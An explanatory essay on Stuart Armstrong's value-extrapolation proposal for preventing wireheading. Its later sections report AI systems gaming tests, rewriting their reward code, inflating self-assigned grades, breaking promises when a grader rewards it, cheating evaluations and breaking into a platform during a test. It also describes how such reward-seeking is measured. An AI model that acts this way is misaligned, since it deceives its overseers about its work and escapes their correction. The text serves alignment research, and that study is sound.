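A longer list also has dangers. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that the Bitcoin blockchain, the public record of Bitcoin transactions, reaches a new length almost every day. Any preference could in principle depend on that length. Filan might always want a high bank balance, or he might want a high one only until the blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one afterwards. Past that length, one candidate is the other with its sign flipped. Their average is zero, so an AI that averaged them would ignore the balance. Taking logs doesn't help, because whatever improves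 one candidate makes the other worse.

Armstrong accepted part of this. He said that conservative combination was a placeholder and does not really work for strictly antagonistic values. A goal of making paperclips is easy to combine with human flourishing, because the AI can produce some of each, but a goal that values extreme suffering is not.

Armstrong did not accept that the flipped candidate deserves equal weight, because it is another grue-like case, which the AI should ignore unless Filan's behaviour or statements point to it. A candidate that suddenly cares twice as much about the balance is as plausible as one that flips, and he expected oddities like these to cancel out. This works well enough in a simple case. If the three candidates are X, −X and 2X with equal weights, the average is two thirds of X, and the AI still aims for a high balance.

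Filan asked how the program would know which candidates to pair off in this way. Armstrong returned to the remedies he proposes for grue and suggested that the program score each candidate on all of them at once. This would probably rule out the blockchain candidate. But it means that listing candidates and choosing among them are not separate tasks, because the AI needs a lot of information about human values just to keep absurd candidates off the list, including that people care about happiness and not about the length of a blockchain.

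### Where the decision to ask comes from

The obvious way to choose between R1 and R2 is to ask people which they meant. A commenter under "Value extrapolation vs Wireheading" asked how an AI would come to do this. If external reward still trains the AI as before, the AI still has an incentive to take over the reward. The decision to consult humans must come from some change in how the AI works, and the commenter complained that the proposal did not explain that change.

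An AI that is uncertain about what people want can have a reason to ask them. Suppose the AI in the 100-unit example thinks R1 and R2 are equally likely to be right. If each reward is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, any split of the resources has an expected score of 0.5. If the AI can instead use one unit to ask and get a reliable answer, it can put the other 99 into the right reward and score 0.99. An AI that maximises log R1 + log R2 as a fixed formula has no such reason to ask, because the answer would not change what it does. An AI that maximises the signal will ask only if asking raises the signal. The commenter is right that a list of candidates is not enough. The AI must also treat the candidates as guesses about what people want, and aim for whichever one is correct.

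Armstrong sees asking a human as a practical stopgap for current systems, not a long-term solution, and he told AXRP that many people had misunderstood this. He explained the difficulty more fully in 2026. A report of where every atom will be might be accurate, but it would mean nothing to its reader, so the AI has to summarise. It must then decide what matters, such as whether to mention the suffering of insects. It is also unclear what counts as pressuring the human. People would want an AI to say "do this or your child dies" if it were true and time were short, but not if the AI had arranged the danger. An AI that could settle such questions well would already be good at extending human values.

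The commenter suggested that the AI instead score each plan by how well the whole process and its outcome fit people's informed or extrapolated preferences at the time of the decision, ignoring any preferences they might have later. This removes the incentive to manipulate people into liking the result. Like judging plans by the AI's current value model, it also gives no credit for a captured signal, provided the score is right. Armstrong in effect replies to this in his 2026 post. People have not yet formed preferences about many future situations, including what would count as trickery in them, so an AI that followed only their current preferences could trick them without violating those preferences. The commenter's wording partly avoids this problem by allowing for extrapolated preferences, but then the score depends on value extrapolation, which makes the two proposals more similar than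 they first appear.

### Noticing, describing and deciding

By 2026 Armstrong was describing value generalisation as a three-part process, modelled on how people handle unfamiliar situations. First, the AI recognises that it is out of distribution in a way that matters for its values. Second, it works out which features should guide its decision. Third, it makes the decision, criticises it and revises it, using outside feedback where that helps.

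*Value generalisation 2* argues that the main weakness of current language models is in choosing features. They weigh concepts well once somebody has supplied them, but their verdict depends heavily on the description. When Plato defined man as a featherless biped, Diogenes reportedly held up a plucked chicken. The mistake is obvious if the story mentions a chicken, but if it mentions only a small, pale, rather stupid fellow held by the neck, the fellow sounds human. An AI that describes a captured ticker as "the share price reached a record high" makes the same kind of mistake, and careful reasoning from that description will not correct it.

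The company AI would start this process when it finds that it could set the ticker itself. It would then need to recognise that the ticker and the company's value have become different things, and that its owners care about the value. Armstrong suggests that a candidate reward may be only a proxy for the real goal if it suddenly becomes very easy to maximise. Videos won in the plain sum because they were easy to make, which under this test would be evidence against them. The test is fallible, since new technology sometimes makes a real goal easy to achieve, but the AI can apply it without asking anybody.

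This answers the commenter better than Armstrong did in 2022. A reader of the 2026 post asked how anyone could verify that the AI's actions met its moral goals, and Armstrong replied, "By construction and by design." Developers would build an algorithm for generalising values, test it, and make the generalised values the AI's goals. He pointed to existing research on directing reinforcement-learning agents at uncertain goals. The AI would then consult people as part of pursuing its goal, and would no longer maximise external reward. Armstrong says explicitly that an AI is no use if it works out what people would want but follows other values.

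Armstrong has not supplied the algorithm. He said in the same discussion that he would not share all the details, though he ruled out simply training a model on transcripts of people reasoning about new moral problems. Until the algorithm exists, the commenter's question also applies to the generaliser. If developers train the generaliser by rewarding good generalisations, the grades are a new reward signal, and the training data will fit "generalise well" and "get good grades for generalising" equally. Armstrong similarly warns that people who tune an AI using their grades of its plans may unintentionally make those grades its goal.

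## What experiments show about extrapolation and about tampering

In 2022 Aligned AI released a set of photographs of faces, each with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled photographs, every smiling face carried the word "HAPPY" and every other face carried "SAD". A second, unlabelled set also included smiling faces marked "SAD" and unsmiling faces marked "HAPPY". An algorithm had to use both sets to produce two classifiers, one that went by the expression and one that went by the word, without being told in which unlabelled photographs the two didn't match.

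Armstrong described this to AXRP as a toy model of wireheading. He imagined an AI whose reward depends on images labelled happy or sad, and that later gains the ability to change the text on the images it produces. It can then write "HAPPY" across an image of somebody who isn't smiling. The word represents the reward signal, and the facial expression represents what the signal was supposed to measure.

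An algorithm that reads the word for both tasks gets all the words and half the expressions right, an average of 75%, so only scores above that are interesting. The task gets harder as pictures whose word and expression conflict get rarer. An earlier algorithm, DivDis, tended to work best when about half of the unlabelled pictures conflicted, because the word then doesn't predict the expression. Aligned AI's method scored 92.5% when only 10% conflicted.

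One commenter thought this was a clustering problem. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups, find the two that also appear in the labelled set, and assign the other two in both possible ways. This seems a fair description of the benchmark. The algorithm can find four groups because people have supplied pictures of all four, whereas an AI that had never captured a detector would have no pictures of a captured one. Aligned AI acknowledged this limitation and said it ultimately wanted a method that could work from a single conflicting image, or from one that the AI had only predicted.

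The double-digit pictures, in which unlabelled data determine which features are worth separating, came from the same practical work on images. Armstrong's team had turned to experiments because the theory seemed developed enough to need them.

### Running past the coin

The next test used an agent that acts in CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and lava, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reported that an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end still plays competently when the coin is somewhere else, but it often misses the coin and runs to the end of the level.

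In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested Aligned AI's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) on this problem. They trained an ordinary agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. The ACE agent also explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, where it received no reward, and saved the images from its first 50 steps in each. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

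A "prudent" version of the agent then pursued the average of the two candidate rewards. Another version showed a person two pictures, each typical of a high score on one candidate, and the person picked the right one. This agent practised for 100,000 steps in the new levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 fresh levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
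|---|---|
| Moves or jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human answer | 71.70% |

The first row serves as a baseline, because an agent can pick up many coins simply by running into them. Compared with that baseline, the ordinary agent gained 3.63 percentage points, probably by avoiding monsters and lava, and the ACE agent with one human answer gained 16.20. Some of the ACE agent's gain might come from its extra practice in the new levels, which the ordinary agent did not have, although 100,000 steps is very little compared with 200 million. The agents' behaviour is better evidence that the goal had changed. In one level, the ordinary agent had passed the coin and was jumping up and down against the right-hand wall. In the same situation, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

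The best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and the success rate doesn't separate deaths from mistakes about the goal. ACE is also proprietary, so it is hard for outsiders to work out why it succeeded. The prudent agent's task was also fairly easy, because an agent can often reach both the coin and the wall, whereas making people happy and making videos of happy people draw on the same limited resources.

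CoinRun also has a much simpler fix. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level. The resulting agent found coins anywhere in a level, with no special algorithm.

Armstrong made the same criticism of his own benchmarks in 2026. *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, retells an old story about a vision system that was supposed to detect tanks in forests but learned to detect the weather. Aligned AI had recreated this story, and ACE separated tanks from darkness. But Armstrong pointed out that a well-trained image model could probably do this too, just by having seen enough tanks and forests. That would be "increasing the training data until the benchmarks are in-distribution", and would not test extrapolation. He concluded that researchers must also control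 what information and methods an algorithm can use.

None of these tests includes an agent that can take control of its own reward. The faces algorithm only classifies pictures, and nothing the CoinRun agent does in the game can change how the program awards the reward. The experiments do support part of Armstrong's proposal by showing that an algorithm can find two candidate rewards that training did not distinguish, and that one human answer can be enough to choose between them. In both cases, though, the candidates were visible in the images, and the algorithm could not interfere with the person who answered.

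### Whether agents come to want reward

Value extrapolation is a remedy for systems that would otherwise pursue the reward signal. Some researchers doubt that training on reward produces such systems.

The best-known statement of this doubt is Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argued that deep reinforcement learning will not, by default, produce agents that primarily value reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A reward optimizer trained to eat pizza, for example, would choose the reward over the pizza. In training, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If an agent was thinking about pizza when it did what was rewarded, training strengthens those thoughts.

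Turner later specified that the essay was about model-free policy-gradient methods. These adjust an agent's behaviour directly in response to past rewards, without giving it a model for planning how to get future ones. Critics said this leaves out the systems worth worrying about. A planning agent can work out that tampering would increase its reward even if it has never tried it, and a language model has been trained on a great deal of text by people who plan. Turner conceded part of this in 2025. He had argued that an agent would form its goals before it knew anything about reward, but language models already understand the concept when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it. He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce them spontaneously.

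Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, applies a similar view to agents that do plan. In his account, an agent comes to want the noticeable things that tended to come just before reward. Suppose it gets a reward whenever somebody presses a red button. It will probably come to want the button pressed, and will seize the button if it can. But it won't necessarily want to break open the wall and short the wire behind the button, even if it knows how buttons work. If it did short the wire, it would get a reward, its values would change and it would want to do it again. Until then, it judges the plan by its current values. Byrnes compares this to a person who understands addictive drugs and has no wish to take them.

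The person Byrnes was debating found this too delicate. They argued that a very stupid agent would be content with videos of the button, a smarter one would want the real button, and one slightly smarter still might want the wire. Byrnes answered that an agent that keeps learning would notice that videos bring no reward, and that wanting the button rather than the wire is a preference, not a mistake that more intelligence would correct. His opponent thought that people's reluctance to wirehead came from evolution, and that designers would have to supply something similar from outside the agent's own learning.

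Even if Byrnes is right, his agent wireheads by Armstrong's definition, because the button is a small measuring device and the agent takes control of it instead of doing what the button was meant to encourage. Byrnes's argument therefore makes the kind of tampering closest to the reward itself less likely, but not tampering with the barometers or the stock ticker. On his account, the outcome also depends on which of several things that occurred together in training the agent came to care about, which is the question Armstrong wants to use extrapolation to answer.

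### Gaming the test and changing the grade

Language models often game their tests, for example by writing code that returns the answers a test expects without solving the problem. The measuring system still works as designed, and the model exploits a gap in it. Turner argued in 2025 that almost all reported "reward hacking" is of this kind and is little evidence of whether models have reward as a goal.

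Attempts to alter the grading itself were rare in the earlier experiments. In the 2024 Anthropic experiment *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, researchers trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. The model changed that code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner cites this as evidence for his view, because the model could easily have changed the code but almost never did.

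Africa and Ting, whose proof about tampering came up earlier, gave small language models a much more obvious opportunity to tamper by letting them grade their own answers. When the grade determined the reward, the models gave themselves better grades without becoming more accurate, particularly when summarising texts. Models that graded themselves but received rewards from elsewhere did not inflate their grades. This is small-scale wireheading, and it appeared when controlling the reward signal was an ordinary part of the task and training could easily reinforce the behaviour.

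Some cases are hard to classify. Commenters on Turner's 2025 essay discussed a model that was supposed to make a program run faster but changed the timer instead. One commenter thought this looked like tampering. Another classified the timer as an input to the reward, like a camera. Under Everitt and colleagues' scheme, interfering with such an input is also tampering.

None of these rates shows why a model did what it did. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and Apollo Research, tried to measure motives more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They define reward-seeking as forming a picture of the grader and acting on what the model believes the grader rewards. In one example, a model late in training is asked for a random odd number and answers 4 after a stray block of data reveals that the grader rewards even numbers.

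Their method changes what a model believes about its grader. The researchers train one copy of a model on invented documents in which graders reward one style of code and the developer wants the opposite style, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The "grader gap" is the difference between how often the two copies use the first style. If the first copy uses it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The gap is zero if the model ignores both preferences and negative if it follows the developer's. Without this opposition between grader and developer, a model might adopt the grader's style simply because it assumed that users liked it too.

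Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run for capabilities, with no safety training. The gap grew over the run. When the documents put the user, the developer and a fictional law in conflict, with no grader involved, the gaps stayed small.

The same happened with honesty. In one test, a model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then cannot finish its task without it. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded had only a slight effect on whether the early version kept its promise, but a large effect on whether the late version did.

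As a check, the researchers measured a model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had deliberately trained to exploit its tests. Its average gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second model trained this way, which Redwood thought had learned the habit less strongly, had a far smaller gap. The method seems to measure something real. But the o3 versions were intermediate ones without safety training, and the graders existed only in documents.

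Reward-seeking in this sense is also weaker than wireheading, because a model can try to please a grader without trying to control it. The measurement doesn't distinguish wanting approval for its own sake from wanting it as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several related motives are about as plausible as a desire for reward. If so, an AI that lists "what people wanted" and "the reward signal" as its candidates may omit the one that training instilled.

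A commenter on Armstrong's 2026 research plan pointed to two cases in which models did more than please a grader. METR, an independent evaluator, had failed to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so much. A more capable model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in connection with a task it was being tested on.

Neither model took control of the reward that trains it and then kept collecting that reward, as the agent in the theoretical argument does. But the small numbers from 2024 may be a poor guide to what more capable models will attempt.

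### Whether models already extrapolate

A reader of Aligned AI's CoinRun results questioned whether dangerous systems would need help noticing that a goal is ambiguous. The reader argued that an AI that can do science has to notice when two hypotheses fit its data equally well. If it came across a coin in the middle of a level, it would realize that its goal could be either "get the coin" or "go right", and would try both or ask somebody. An AI that couldn't do this would be too weak to improve itself, and therefore much less dangerous.

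This is a good argument about noticing the ambiguity. Trying both hypotheses is less reassuring when one of them is that the goal is the reward signal itself, because the agent would find that tampering produces reward every time. Asking a person helps only if the AI already wants to know what people meant.

In 2026 Armstrong claimed that current language models lack this general skill. He calls it "strong generalisation", the mix of abilities that lets people pursue their aims in new situations without losing track of what is going on. He thinks only humans have it and that language models and similar systems will probably never develop it. He thinks these systems recombine vast amounts of training data, which is why they pass almost any benchmark but then fail in odd places.

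Armstrong tried his disguised description of Diogenes's plucked chicken on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The model took the small, pale fellow in the description for a human. It mentioned the story of Plato and Diogenes and recommended a plucked bird as a better counterexample, but did not identify the fellow as one. The failure is striking, but it comes from a single prompt, and Armstrong admits that the wording was misleading. A commenter objected that Diogenes's audience could see the chicken, while the model had only a few words of description. Armstrong agreed that a system with a good description of the scene would pass this test, but expected it to fail some other test.

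Results in mathematics count against the broad claim. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's top school-age mathematicians. The problems are new each year, so a system that only rearranged solutions it had read would be unlikely to do so well. Armstrong allowed that he might be wrong about this. He wrote that if models do generalise strongly, his research becomes more urgent, because developers need a method for extending values before AIs get too good at everything else.

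Mathematics is also a favourable case, because a computer can check proofs and training can reward the ones that pass. Armstrong argues that no such check exists for values. An AI can drop the concept of a vital force if it stops being useful for predicting the world. An AI instructed to prevent suffering, however, has to keep the concept of suffering and decide what the word should now cover, which no observation will settle.

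Another commenter thought that models get most of this from their training data. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so their values should extend to about as many situations as people's do, and become uncertain in roughly the same places. The commenter found this only partly comforting, because people care a lot about being known to behave well, and behave less well when nobody is watching. The commenter expected models that imitate people to do the same, even before reinforcement learning makes the problem worse.

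Some direct evidence goes against the optimistic half of this. In 2025, nine widely used language models did badly on a test with much the same structure as the faces benchmark. In the examples given to the models, a user's deeper value, such as avoiding harm, always appeared with a superficial preference, such as a liking for formal language. When the two conflicted, the models mostly followed the superficial preference. Larger models were not reliably better. Telling the models to follow the deeper value helped somewhat, but they still did so less than half the time. These models are now old, and the result may not hold for their successors.

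Armstrong expects greater intelligence to give a model knowledge of people's values, but not to make it act on that knowledge, and whether it acts matters more for wireheading. The late version of o3 fits this description. It could keep a promise when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, but was much more willing to break one when it believed the opposite. The model that answered 4 when asked for an odd number also understood the request.

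Developers can influence which values a model takes from its training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing the principles their developers wanted them to follow, before giving them the usual training in good behaviour. Two models that then received identical training could end up with different values, depending on which principles the documents discussed. The method also substantially reduced harmful behaviour by models working as agents. But developers had to write the principles down first, and value extrapolation is hard in cases that nobody has thought to write about.
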